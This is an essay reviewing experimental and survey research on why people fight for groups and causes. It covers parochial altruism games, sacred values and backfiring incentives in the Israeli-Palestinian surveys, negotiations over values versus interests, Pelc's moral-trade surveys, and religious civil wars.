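A player who is indifferent to outsiders (γ = 0) contributes if she values a comrade's coin at more than half of one of her own. A player who is indifferent to her comrades contributes if she dislikes outsiders enough (γ < −⅓). Someone watching the game can't tell these two players apart. A player who values everyone's coins as much as her own never contributes, because each coin in the fund reduces the six players' combined total by one coin.

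### Fighting for pay and fighting at a loss

Suppose the fund still pays out a coin and a half for each coin contributed, but all of it goes to the contributor. Each coin she spends on the attack now earns her a profit of half a coin, and her comrades get nothing. This changes only the motive for joining in. The harm to the other group is the same as before, and if everyone contributes everything, all six players still end up with nothing.

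In *Egoism and Altruism in Intergroup Conflict*, Varaine, Magni-Berton and colleagues (2024) compared two intergroup prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory. One was designed to capture the desire to gain personally from conflict, and the other the desire to sacrifice for one's group. The egoistic motive produced about 40% more conflict than the altruistic one.

The altruistic motive produced about 70% as much conflict as the egoistic one. If the players had all been selfish, a game in which fighting costs the fighter should have produced no conflict. The experiment supports the ordinary view that people fight more when they gain from it, but also suggests many will fight even when they don't.

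Varaine and colleagues found that parochial altruism produced more conflict than egoism when the other members of the player's group were also parochial altruists and the rival group was both aggressive and rich. Perhaps it is easier to make a sacrifice when comrades are making one, attacking an aggressive group can seem like defence, and taking money from rich people can seem fair.

Simmel claimed that people who fight for a cause fight more radically and with less mercy. The laboratory evidence counts against a broad version of this claim, that unselfish motives generally cause more conflict than selfish ones, but much less against what Simmel wrote, which was about people who already see themselves as representatives of something larger. A laboratory group contains whoever signed up, and most members are probably only mildly devoted to it. A sect or a revolutionary party consists largely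 of people who chose to join, so the first condition will often hold there, and the second holds in most wars once they have begun. The 40% figure would therefore be a poor guide to how a committed movement behaves when a rich and hostile state attacks it.

Simmel also thought that impersonal struggles were hard to settle. How much people contribute to a fight is weak evidence of whether he was right, because someone who contributes heavily might also welcome a fair settlement.

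### When players can help without harming

In the basic game, players can help their own group only by hurting the other. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) removed this restriction in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*. Their players could contribute to either of two pools. Both helped the player's group at a personal cost, but one also harmed the other group.

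With the invented payoffs, a player who would contribute to the peaceful pool would prefer the harmful one only if γ is below zero, meaning she counts an outsider's loss as a gain. The choice between the pools therefore distinguishes loyalty to one's own group from hatred of outsiders. The table below shows what four kinds of player would do in each game.

| Player | Fighting costs the fighter | Fighting pays the fighter | Player can choose a peaceful pool |
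|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0, γ = 0) | Keeps her coins | Fights | Keeps her coins |
| Loyal, with slight concern for outsiders (α = 1, γ = 0.1) | Fights | Fights | Helps peacefully |
| Equally concerned for everyone (α = 1, γ = 1) | Keeps her coins | Keeps her coins | Helps peacefully |
| Hostile to outsiders (α = 0, γ = −1) | Fights | Fights | Harms |

In the experiment, players contributed almost exclusively to the peaceful pool. Letting group members talk before the game increased cooperation within the group but not aggression towards rivals. Much of what looks like hostility in the basic game may therefore come from players who want to help their own group and have no other way to do it.

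Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Columbus and colleagues (2024) review several experiments in *Personality correlates of out-group harm* and note that people with more concern for others consistently cooperate more with their own group, but don't harm the other group when they can cooperate peacefully.

There is some contrary evidence. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015) let people choose between helping, harming and doing both. They found what they call strong aggression, in which people harmed others without strategic reason and left everyone worse off, themselves included. The aggression also helped sustain cooperation within the group over time. If this is common, a group that gives up its enemies might find it harder to hold together, as Simmel thought happened to minorities that accept concessions.

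### Harm as a by-product

Peaceful help may also be less effective than harmful help. Suppose the harmful fund in the invented game pays each member 0.6 of a coin for each coin contributed, while a peaceful fund pays 0.5. A player who values her comrades' coins as much as her own will now choose the harmful fund as long as γ is below 0.2. She may regret the other group's losses and still cause them because her own group gets slightly more.

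People behave in roughly this way. The conference paper *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* reports two laboratory experiments in which players could invest in projects that benefited their own group. The projects differed in how much they paid in the first experiment (132 participants), and in whether they paid all members equally in the second (210 participants). Some players preferred a project that harmed the other group to a harmless one if the harmless one paid less or divided the money unequally.

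After every round, the players saw how much the other group had cost them, and this harm led them to retaliate. Two groups that began with no ill will could therefore enter a costly cycle of revenge because the members of each group wanted to be generous or fair to one another. A negotiator might break the cycle early by offering both groups a harmless project that paid equally well, but this may not be enough once people want revenge for its own sake.

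Unselfishness can also prolong a fight by keeping people in it. *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave* (2024) describes contests between attackers and defenders in which the defenders could leave their group. In three preregistered experiments with a total of 602 participants, defenders were more likely to leave when leaving cost little and when they disliked risk. Those who cared more about others were more likely to stay and fight, and their staying increased the conflict and its costs.

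This result is the closest laboratory evidence for the idea that unselfish fighters ignore personal costs, and it supports a modest version of that idea. But the people who stayed sometimes left part of the defence to their comrades. They also stayed to defend a group under attack, which most people would call loyal, and the result doesn't suggest that they would have attacked anyone.

Consistent with this pattern, Hu and Treich (2018) show theoretically in *Intergroup Conflict with Intragroup Altruism* that more altruism within a group raises total fighting effort in a contest between groups. In Esteban and Ray's model, a greater weight on fellow members has the same effect.

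### Why altruism and hostility might go together

A person could be loyal to insiders without being hostile to outsiders, or hostile without being loyal. In *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a reason why the two traits might have evolved together. Each trait puts its owner at a disadvantage, since an altruist gives away resources that a selfish neighbour keeps, and a hostile person gets into fights and misses chances to deal peacefully with strangers. In computer simulations of conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans, neither trait could survive alone, but the two could survive together because hostility led to wars between groups, and groups with more hostile altruists tended to win them.

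The simulated populations moved between a peaceful state, in which most people were tolerant and selfish, and a warlike one, in which parochial altruists were more common. This result shows only what could have happened under the model's assumptions. According to Böhm and colleagues, critics have attacked the assumptions about biological evolution so heavily that most scholars now find a biological interpretation implausible. The model could still describe cultural change, in which people's preferences shift within a lifetime or over a few generations.

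Böhm and colleagues tested that reading in five studies with 1,121 participants. Earlier researchers had inferred hostility from how people divided money between themselves and members of each group. But a thoroughly selfish person gives as little as possible to either group, and so looks free of prejudice. The team therefore added a second task, in which participants divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with none of their own at stake.

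Someone who gives the insider as much as possible counts as weakly parochial. A strongly parochial person makes the insider poorer in order to hurt the outsider even more. In the pooled measurements from all five studies, 43% showed concern for other individuals and roughly equal concern for both groups, while 14% combined concern for other individuals with weak parochialism. Another 37% were selfish, and most of these were weakly parochial. All other types, including the strongly parochial, made up about 6%. The samples don't represent any population, but willingness to hurt one's own group in order to hurt the other group more seems to have been rare in them.

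Altruism and parochialism tended to predict conflict separately. When 193 fans of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played the basic game, the more altruistic and the more parochial fans each contributed more to the fight. Together with age and gender, the two measures accounted for only 12% of the variation. Another 425 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, played the version with a peaceful pool. Böhm and colleagues found that altruism predicted contributions to both pools, but more strongly to the peaceful one, while parochialism predicted giving more to the harmful pool and less to the peaceful one.

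They also studied the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples across the borders with Kenya and South Sudan. Among participants from a dangerous border area, 54% had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16% of those from the interior. The border participants were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom but no more parochial towards a hostile neighbouring group. Across both areas, 100 of the 111 people were already weakly parochial. The difference in altruism doesn't prove that violence makes people more altruistic, since altruists may be more willing to fight.

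In the last study, 236 Americans made decisions about two pairs of opposed groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. They were slightly more parochial where they perceived more conflict, but just as altruistic. Choi and Bowles's model treats hostility to outsiders as one general attitude, but these participants' hostility depended on the opposing group. A peace agreement might therefore reduce hostility between two groups without changing how loyal people are to their own group.

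### From a group to a cause

In all the games with two groups, a player who sacrifices for the group still has a goal that refers to herself, because she wants *her* group to do well. If she moved permanently to the other side and came to identify with it, she would want that side to win. By contrast, a Lutheran who moved to a Calvinist town would still want people to worship in the Lutheran way. Even the Democrats and Republicans in the games could only win money for fellow supporters and could not change a law.

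The stakes were also low. In the first of the Max Planck studies, participants got €8 for about 40 minutes' work, and a third of them got a bonus of around €10. With so little money to lose, people may have sacrificed more readily for their group than they would in a war. The games may also understate how much people would give up, because few people care as much about a game as about their church.

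Gershon and Fridman (2022) studied something closer to a real cause in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*. In six preregistered studies of abortion, gun rights and party politics, they asked people to choose between taking support away from their own side and giving support to the other. Participants consistently preferred to harm their own side. In one experiment with an incentive to answer truthfully, participants took more than three times as much from their own side as they would have had to give their opponents.

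This choice harms the cause, even though it looks like extreme devotion to it. The participants believed that their own side used money more effectively than the other. If they were right, taking $3 from a campaign for gun control sets it back more than three times as far as giving $1 to its opponents, so someone who cared only about gun laws would give the opponents the dollar. Gershon and Fridman conclude that people were protecting their identity, and felt that supporting the other side was less compatible with their values than harming their own. This motive is partly self-regarding, and it can make people refuse a compromise that would serve their impersonal goal.

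The refusal may not extend to individuals on the other side. Kasper, Böhm and colleagues (2023) replied in a letter entitled *Individuals benefit individual out-group members rather than harm in-group members*. A gun-control supporter who would never give a dollar to the gun lobby might still rather give one to a gun owner than take one from a fellow campaigner.

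## Surveys and negotiation experiments on values

Few people care about the coins in a laboratory game as much as they care about abortion or Jerusalem, so psychologists and political scientists have asked people to judge or negotiate deals on issues they already have moral views about. Some respondents became angrier when the offer improved. Others said they would happily bargain with a political opponent. Almost all the deals were hypothetical, and people might respond differently to real ones in both cases.

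### Taboo trade-offs

A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as a vote for cash. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as so important that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. They note that people's actual choices may differ from what the community professes.

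The first experiment involved 127 students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists. The students rated five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, human organs, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. On a seven-point index of outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected strongly to the taboo purchases, while libertarians barely minded them. Only 12 students counted as consistent libertarians, but the contrast suggests that communities decide which things, such as kidneys, are priceless.

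After thinking about such purchases, students also said they were more willing to take political action. Tetlock and colleagues asked them whether they would help to fight a fictional ballot proposition to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals' willingness averaged 5.68 out of 7 if they had just read the list of taboo purchases and 4.35 if they had not. Conservatives showed a similar difference. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, in which people feel soiled by a thought and want to make up for it, but they accept that the list may simply have made the threat seem more real.

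In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In another he had one liver for two dying boys, a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The readers' outrage at him, again out of 7, was as follows.

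| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Spent the money on other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spent the money on saving Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Chose between two boys (average of both choices) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Robert looked wiser if he thought for a long time when choosing between two boys, but worse if he did so when choosing between a boy and money, even if he then saved the boy. This is a problem for negotiators, who have to consider offers before they can reject them. A leader who spends a month considering an offer for a holy place may lose his followers' trust even if he refuses it. Simmel's representatives of a cause therefore have a reason to appear unwilling to compromise, whatever they privately think of the terms.

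The taboo is less rigid than the outrage suggests. Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert's case would be easy to redescribe, since new equipment and better doctors presumably save lives too. Such findings led some researchers to call these values "pseudosacred" and to expect that people would give them up if offered enough in return.

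### Settlers, refugees and students

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested that expectation on people with much more at stake than American students. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. Some also said they would reject any such compromise however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues call this group moral absolutists. The absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

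Each survey contained two experiments, both on deals that involved a two-state solution. A random third of the participants judged the deal alone, another third judged it with an added incentive, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Participants | What their own side gives up | Added incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognises the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
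| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Recognises the legitimacy of the refugees' right of return, without admitting any | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land of Israel |
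| Refugees | Their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognises the Jewish people's right to Israel, with refugees settling only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

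The incentive made participants who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. It made absolutist students and settlers angrier and more supportive of violence in every experiment, and absolutist refugees showed the same pattern.

Ginges and colleagues suggest that absolutists follow a moral rule against measuring sacred things in ordinary terms, so a larger incentive breaks the rule more blatantly. Lexical priority, in which no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing the sacred one, doesn't explain why adding money would make a deal worse. A settler who put the land above everything else would reject the deal with or without the billion dollars, but the money couldn't make it worse. If he cared only about settling the land, he might even find the money useful.

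Settlers also reacted badly when the incentive was a life free of war and terrorism, which an agent who wanted the world to go well would normally count as a gain. That offer is harder to see as an insultingly small bribe than the billion dollars a year, which came to only about $140 for each of Israel's roughly seven million people at the time. Feeling insulted by the amount therefore may not fully explain the absolutists' reaction.

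The symbolic concessions added nothing practical to the deals. For example, Israel declared that it gave up its sacred right to the West Bank, but the deal had already put a Palestinian state there. Yet the concessions made absolutists in all three groups less angry. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among students, and the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack fell by about half among refugees. On average, settlers and refugees also predicted less support in their own communities for violent opposition, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker among settlers. The concessions didn't make anyone more confident that the deal would work, so participants weren't just reading them as a sign of good faith.

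Two interviews that Ginges and colleagues quote suggest that some leaders think similarly. In June 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that he had no objection in principle to a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, but that Israel should first apologise for 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man wanted a statement that the other side regarded as a betrayal. Other leaders ruled out making such statements. *What Sustains Wars* reports that Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 2009 that "I will never accept the existence of a state of Israel".

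### How far the backfire extends

The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes an article in which Atran says that he, Ginges and the psychologist Douglas Medin also found the backfire in interviews, experiments and surveys with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The issues included Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. If nuclear capability can become sacred within a few years, almost any disputed issue could, and the absolutism can't come from scripture alone.

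These results all come from one research programme, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of findings from rival teams. The programme's members still draw much the same practical lesson as they did in 2007. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent review from the group, concludes that trying to buy off committed fighters "could well backfire" and that business-like negotiations would probably fail.

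The measure of sacredness is also crude. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* notes that some researchers measure it with one question, which asks whether the respondent would refuse to compromise the value for material benefits. People who say they would refuse are also more inclined to endorse dying, or killing civilians, for the value, but that correlation may partly reflect a tendency to make strong statements. The backfire effect is better evidence because the experiments compare absolutists who saw different offers, and that tendency would affect both groups equally.

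Absolutists also don't necessarily stop two publics from agreeing. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* surveyed representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians on 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them, about a fifth, to the status quo. The popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone and the release of prisoners, along with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Both publics generally preferred such deals to ones built around an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains.

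This is consistent with the backfire, because most people can prefer a deal to the status quo while a minority grows more violent with every improvement to the deal. Whether the deal survives then depends on how much damage the minority can do.

### The same points, as interests and as values

Surveys of real disputes can't separate people's values from everything else about them. But in a negotiation experiment, researchers can keep the payoffs the same and change only whether the issues concern the negotiators' interests or their values.

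These experiments usually have a solution that is better for both sides than splitting everything, but not obvious. In the dispute over a town's church and school, for example, the Lutheran and the Calvinist get 3 points each if each takes the one that matters more to him, but only 2 each if they share both. Psychologists call the better solution integrative, and to reach it the negotiators have to give way completely on some issues.

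Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen (2000), in *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions*, found that people negotiating about interests were more likely than people negotiating about values to start out believing that one side's gain must be the other's loss. In *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), Harinck and De Dreu found that people negotiating about interests nevertheless reached higher joint outcomes than those negotiating about values.

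The difference arose from how pairs responded to an impasse. Pairs with plenty of time reached an early impasse more often than pairs in a hurry. If they were negotiating over interests, the impasse prompted them to look for integrative solutions, which they did much more in the later part of the negotiation. It had no such effect on pairs negotiating over values. The gap in joint outcomes was therefore widest under low time pressure, because the extra time helped pairs negotiating over interests more.

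*Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) reviews several later experiments with similar results. Negotiators in value conflicts neglect good trade-offs even when told the other side's priorities. They seem to concentrate on limiting the harm to each value, so they settle for a middle position on every issue or fail to agree on some issues. In the dispute over the church and school, the two sides would share both and lose a point each.

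An agent who only wanted his values to prevail as much as possible would take the 3 points. Research cited by Schuster and colleagues also suggests that people who act on their values adjust their behaviour less to how effective it is. This makes it much harder to use these experiments as evidence about impersonal goals. The negotiators leave the world worse by their own standards, which suggests that they are protecting something besides the state of the world.

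A leading explanation is that value conflicts threaten people's identity, and attempts to improve such negotiations give it some support. In experiments by Harinck and Druckman, asking people to think positively about the other party beforehand removed the disadvantage of value conflicts, but reminding them of the costs of the dispute or giving them a shared identity did not. Thinking positively about the other party doesn't change the issues or the payoffs, so opposed values can't be the only reason the people it helped were failing.

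Schuster and colleagues tried a different remedy with 253 people who negotiated online with a simulated counterpart. They encouraged some participants to be collaborative, curious and creative, expecting this to produce more integrative trade-offs. It did among participants negotiating for practical benefits, but not among those negotiating over values.

The encouragement did make people negotiating over values happier with the result. Without it, they rated the outcome lower than people who had reached the same objective outcome while negotiating over benefits, and they had less respect for their counterpart as a person of equal worth. The encouragement removed both differences. The finding about respect came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. If it holds, a settlement over values could be fragile even when its terms are good, because the people who signed it think less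 of it and of each other.

Moral conviction may have such effects because it differs in kind from other strong attitudes. Schuster and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-authors, who compared strong moral attitudes with strong nonmoral ones. Strong moral attitudes made people less tolerant of those who disagreed and less friendly towards them. Groups with mixed moral attitudes also had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling the matter. That is worrying because a procedure, such as a lottery, may be the only way left to settle a conflict when the stake can't be divided.

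### Pelc's case for moral trade

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc is more hopeful. In his draft paper *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, he develops Ord's idea of a bargain that makes the world better according to both parties' moral views, and asks whether ordinary Americans would accept one.

He first distinguishes moral trade from ordinary trade, in which people gain from having different tastes. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that her neighbour prefers raspberries, because it leaves more blueberries for her and gives them something to swap. But a vegetarian whose neighbour eats meat would rather he shared her view, even if his eating meat lets her offer him a deal. Moral traders would therefore always prefer agreement to the best possible trade.

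If a Jewish and a Christian colleague cover each other's shifts on their holy days, both act on moral beliefs, but neither cares how the other spends the day. Each is better off because the other's beliefs differ, so Pelc classes the swap as ordinary trade rather than moral trade.

The argument is sound for someone who wants the whole town to worship rightly, since his neighbour's error is what he objects to. It is less clearly sound for a conservationist, who wants the farmers to share her view so that they will help her. If the forest is safe, she has no reason to mind what they think. Many people mind anyway, which may be why the symbolic concessions worked on the absolutists. An opponent who acknowledges your claim moves a little closer to sharing your belief, whereas one who only offers payment does not.

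It also means that moral traders, unlike the berry traders, can hold out and try to convert each other. A missionary who expects to convert his neighbour within a year has little reason to sign a ten-year compromise.

### What 4,300 Americans said

Pelc ran two surveys in 2024. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined having $100 to give to a political cause while someone called Taylor had $100 for the opposite one. Respondents could agree to send both donations instead to a charity they had chosen, such as a children's hospital. Of the respondents, 86% agreed when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73% agreed when they were pro-choice and pro-life.

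Pelc meant the second survey to be a harder test. He questioned 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the first four days of November, just before the presidential election, and replaced the chosen charity with the conservation of public parks. About 83% still accepted. Strong partisans accepted less often than moderate ones (78% against 88%), but whether the survey described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed made almost no difference.

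Pelc had expected a committed opponent to make the deal more attractive, because it would stop someone who badly wanted to donate. He suggests that people's dislike of committed opponents cancelled this out. His own equations offer a simpler explanation. A Democrat who gives d dollars to her party, while a Republican gives e dollars to his, gets

U = γd − γe + α(200 − d − e)

where γ is how much she cares about a dollar of party funding and α how much she cares about a dollar for the parks. If both donate $100 to their parties, she gets 0. If both give to the parks, she gets 200α, which is better however partisan she is. Her opponent's commitment doesn't appear in the formula at all.

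Her own commitment matters only if he might cheat. If she gives to the parks and he gives to his party anyway, she gets 100α − 100γ. Suppose he cheats with probability q. Taking the deal is then worth more to her than refusing it if

q < 2α/(α + γ)

This last step isn't in Pelc's paper, but it follows from his formula. If she cares three times as much about her party as about the parks, she should accept a risk of cheating of up to 50%. If she cares nine times as much, she should accept only up to 20%. Strong partisans would be warier of the deal, even if they had no objection to the bargain itself, because they would lose more if the promise were broken.

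The reasons people gave fit this fairly well. Pelc asked everyone in the first survey to pick the main reason they might hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals about political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
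| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common single concern on both issues, and Pelc concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. On abortion, the margin between them is smaller than it looks, because the two moral objections together made up 29% of answers, more than distrust did. Having a third party hold the payment could address distrust, but not the feeling that the deal is a betrayal.

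Before the question, some respondents read a short text about how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept it. The effect was concentrated among people whose answers to other questions showed that they judged acts by rules and duties, and it disappeared among those who judged acts mainly by their results. This looks like a mild form of the taboo that Tetlock described, though the text may have put people off the deal just because they dislike Congress.

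The evidence on who accepts moral trades is more mixed than the draft's introduction, which states that consequentialists and liberals are significantly more open to them. Consequentialists were slightly more willing in the first survey, a difference that was only weakly significant, and no more willing in the second. Political ideology made no difference in the first survey. Atheists were clearly more willing in the second, and religious people were less willing the more their religion mattered to them. A later conference abstract, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, adds that making a moral trade may foster tolerance, though in the earlier draft that effect was too small to be statistically significant.

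### Cheap refusals and cheap agreement

Most of Pelc's respondents accepted a bargain with their opponents, while the absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza furiously rejected theirs. But the settlers had to give up the land itself, whereas Pelc's donors gave up nothing that mattered to their cause if the two donations really would have cancelled out. Pelc also offered a second good cause, a children's hospital, in place of the first, and this is unlikely to have seemed like a bribe to anyone.

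Neither group had to act on its answers. A settler who tells an interviewer that no sum would ever be enough gives up no money and may think better of himself. An American who says she would send $100 to sick children also gives up nothing, since the $100 was imaginary, and the answer makes her look kind. Stated answers may therefore exaggerate both people's refusal to sell what is sacred and their willingness to cooperate with the other side. Many of Pelc's respondents may also never have given money to a party, and people who do give tend to hold the strong views that made respondents less willing to cooperate.

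Few actual trades have been recorded. Pelc gives a different account of why Repledge, the site meant to redirect opposed political donations to charity, never got going. He says the American election regulator eventually approved it, but the founder lacked the roughly $2 million he needed, mainly for a system to take card payments. If so, the failure is little evidence of what donors wanted, because nobody found out whether they would use the site.

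Governments and charities have made some moral trades. In 1987 Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since. They show that people will pay for changes that bring them no personal benefit. But Bolivia had no objection to the forest itself, only other uses for the land and the money, so the swaps are little evidence of what happens when each side thinks the other's aim is wrong.

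### Values or team loyalty

An absolutist may refuse money because he cares how the world turns out, or because accepting it would make him a traitor to his people. Either way, the settlers' and refugees' aims are hard to call impersonal, since the settlers want the land for the Jewish people, to whom they belong, and the refugees want to return to their own families' homes.

The programme's own researchers give identity a large role. In Atran's account, as summarised in *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada*, people harden their position in response to an offer when that position marks them as members of a group, they identify strongly with the group, and they believe it is under threat. If this is right, the same offer might do no harm once the threat has passed.

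Loyalty also affects how willing people are to fight for their values. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. When they learned that their peers were less willing, they lowered their own ratings as much for sacred values as for others, though they were more outraged at their peers over the sacred ones. The sample was small, but someone who cared only about the cause would have had no obvious reason to lower his ratings to match his peers', and might even have felt that the cause needed him more.

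One of Pelc's results, however, suggests that moral content produces some resistance of its own, apart from team loyalty. People were more reluctant to make deals about abortion than about the parties, and three times as likely to say that the deal would betray their beliefs. If team loyalty were the main obstacle, they should have been most reluctant about the parties, which are most plainly teams. The difference may partly reflect some people being lukewarm about their party and not minding if it loses $100.

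This resistance may not come from an impersonal goal. A pro-life donor who wanted as few abortions as possible would have reason to accept if she trusted Taylor and thought the donations would cancel out. To refuse on principle, she has to care about her own part in the matter, such as never having bargained over abortion. That concern is moral and may be admirable, but it isn't impersonal, because it refers to her.

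### Altruists who disagree

People who devote themselves to helping others can come to see each other as opposing camps when they disagree about whom to help or how to weigh suffering against happiness. They may then miss trades that would serve both sides, dismiss a good argument because of who made it, or neglect shared aims, such as preventing the very worst outcomes. They should be the best placed to avoid these problems, because they have little to gain personally from their disputes and many of them judge acts by their results. In Ord's example, Victoria and Paul need only notice that one cares about animals and the other about poverty.

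Good intentions may not soften the disagreement much. In 2016 the anthropologist Clark Barrett and his colleagues asked people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional, how they would judge someone who did harm in various circumstances. People in none of the ten societies treated a different moral belief as an excuse. The test case was a man who struck a weak person because he thought it praiseworthy to toughen him up. On average, people judged him more harshly than a man who simply did the harm on purpose. This was the only belief tested, and it is an ugly one, so the result may not extend to a quarrel between two charities. But it suggests that sincerely believing an act is right can count against the person who does it.

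Altruists also have identities to defend. When a colleague argues that another cause matters more, someone who has spent ten years on her own cause and persuaded friends to join her has her identity at stake as well as her ranking of outcomes. She may not notice this, since people seem to react to their own side and the other side before consciously thinking about either.

By contrast, altruists who like and admire each other rarely fight over their values, even when those values conflict badly. A person who cares above all about preventing suffering may keep supporting a movement because her friends are in it, even though she estimates that it slightly increases suffering. This avoids conflict, but two people with opposed goals won't work out what they could offer each other unless they admit that they are opposed.

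## Religious and ideological wars

Wars show better than surveys how much people will give up for a cause. A rebel movement that turns down a settlement loses fighters, and its supporters may lose their homes, whereas a survey respondent who refuses a deal loses nothing. But wars are poor evidence of why people make these sacrifices, because most armies have several motives and researchers cannot assign motives at random.

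If believers refuse to compromise, wars over religion or ideology should end in negotiated settlements less often than wars over land or revenue. Political scientists have tested this on civil wars, which are numerous enough for statistical comparison. There were too few of the older European religious wars for this, but the detailed terms of their settlements survive and show what people were willing to divide with enemies they thought were damned.

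### Religious demands and religious identities

Two sides can belong to different religions and fight over a coalfield, or share a religion and fight over whether the state should enforce it. In *Fighting with Faith*, Svensson (2007) examined religious identity and religious demands separately. For every pairing of a government and a rebel group in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003, he noted each side's religion and whether either side had made explicitly religious demands. Wars in which either side had made such demands were significantly less likely to end in a negotiated settlement. Whether the two sides came from different religious traditions made no difference to the likelihood of a settlement.

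A Muslim movement can share the revenue from a gas field with a Christian government, but religious law for the whole country would bind all its opponents, including Muslim ones. This is close to the contrast between a private and a public prize.

Svensson explains the result by saying that parties who base their demands on a religious tradition come to see the issue as indivisible. This is a claim about the parties' beliefs, and other explanations fit the same figures. A group may take up religious demands because it has already given up on talks, or because it needs money from believers abroad. A government with no religious demands of its own may refuse to negotiate with rebels it regards as fanatics. The result also concerns only how wars end, so we can't infer that religious demands make the fighting longer or more savage. A war without a settlement may be short if one side wins quickly.

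Distrust could produce the same pattern. The political scientists Eric Keels and Krista Wiegand argue in *Mutually Assured Distrust* (2020) that opposed ideologies make it harder for governments and rebels to believe each other's promises. Rebels who lay down their weapons have to trust a government whose ideology may exclude them. If distrust is what keeps them from settling, they might reject even a fair division of something easy to divide, such as seats in a parliament.

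The same problem could explain why some of these wars start again. Nilsson and Svensson, in *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies* (2021), found that civil wars fought over Islamist claims were more likely to recur than others. *Disputes over the Divine* (Svensson and Nilsson, 2018) describes a larger dataset of religious conflicts from 1975 to 2015, including what kind of religious claim each side made and how central the claim was. Conflicts over Islamist claims became more common over the period.

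A religious demand doesn't rule out a settlement, though. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines originally sought an independent Islamic state, but in 2014 it accepted an autonomous region in which Islamic courts judge cases between Muslims. It wanted to rule only its own region, and the government in Manila cared mainly about keeping the country whole. Nepal's Maoists had a goal for the entire country, and they too made peace. In 2006 they agreed to end the war in return for an election to an assembly that would write a new constitution, which let them pursue the same goal through politics. Two years later they won more seats than any other party, and the assembly abolished the monarchy.

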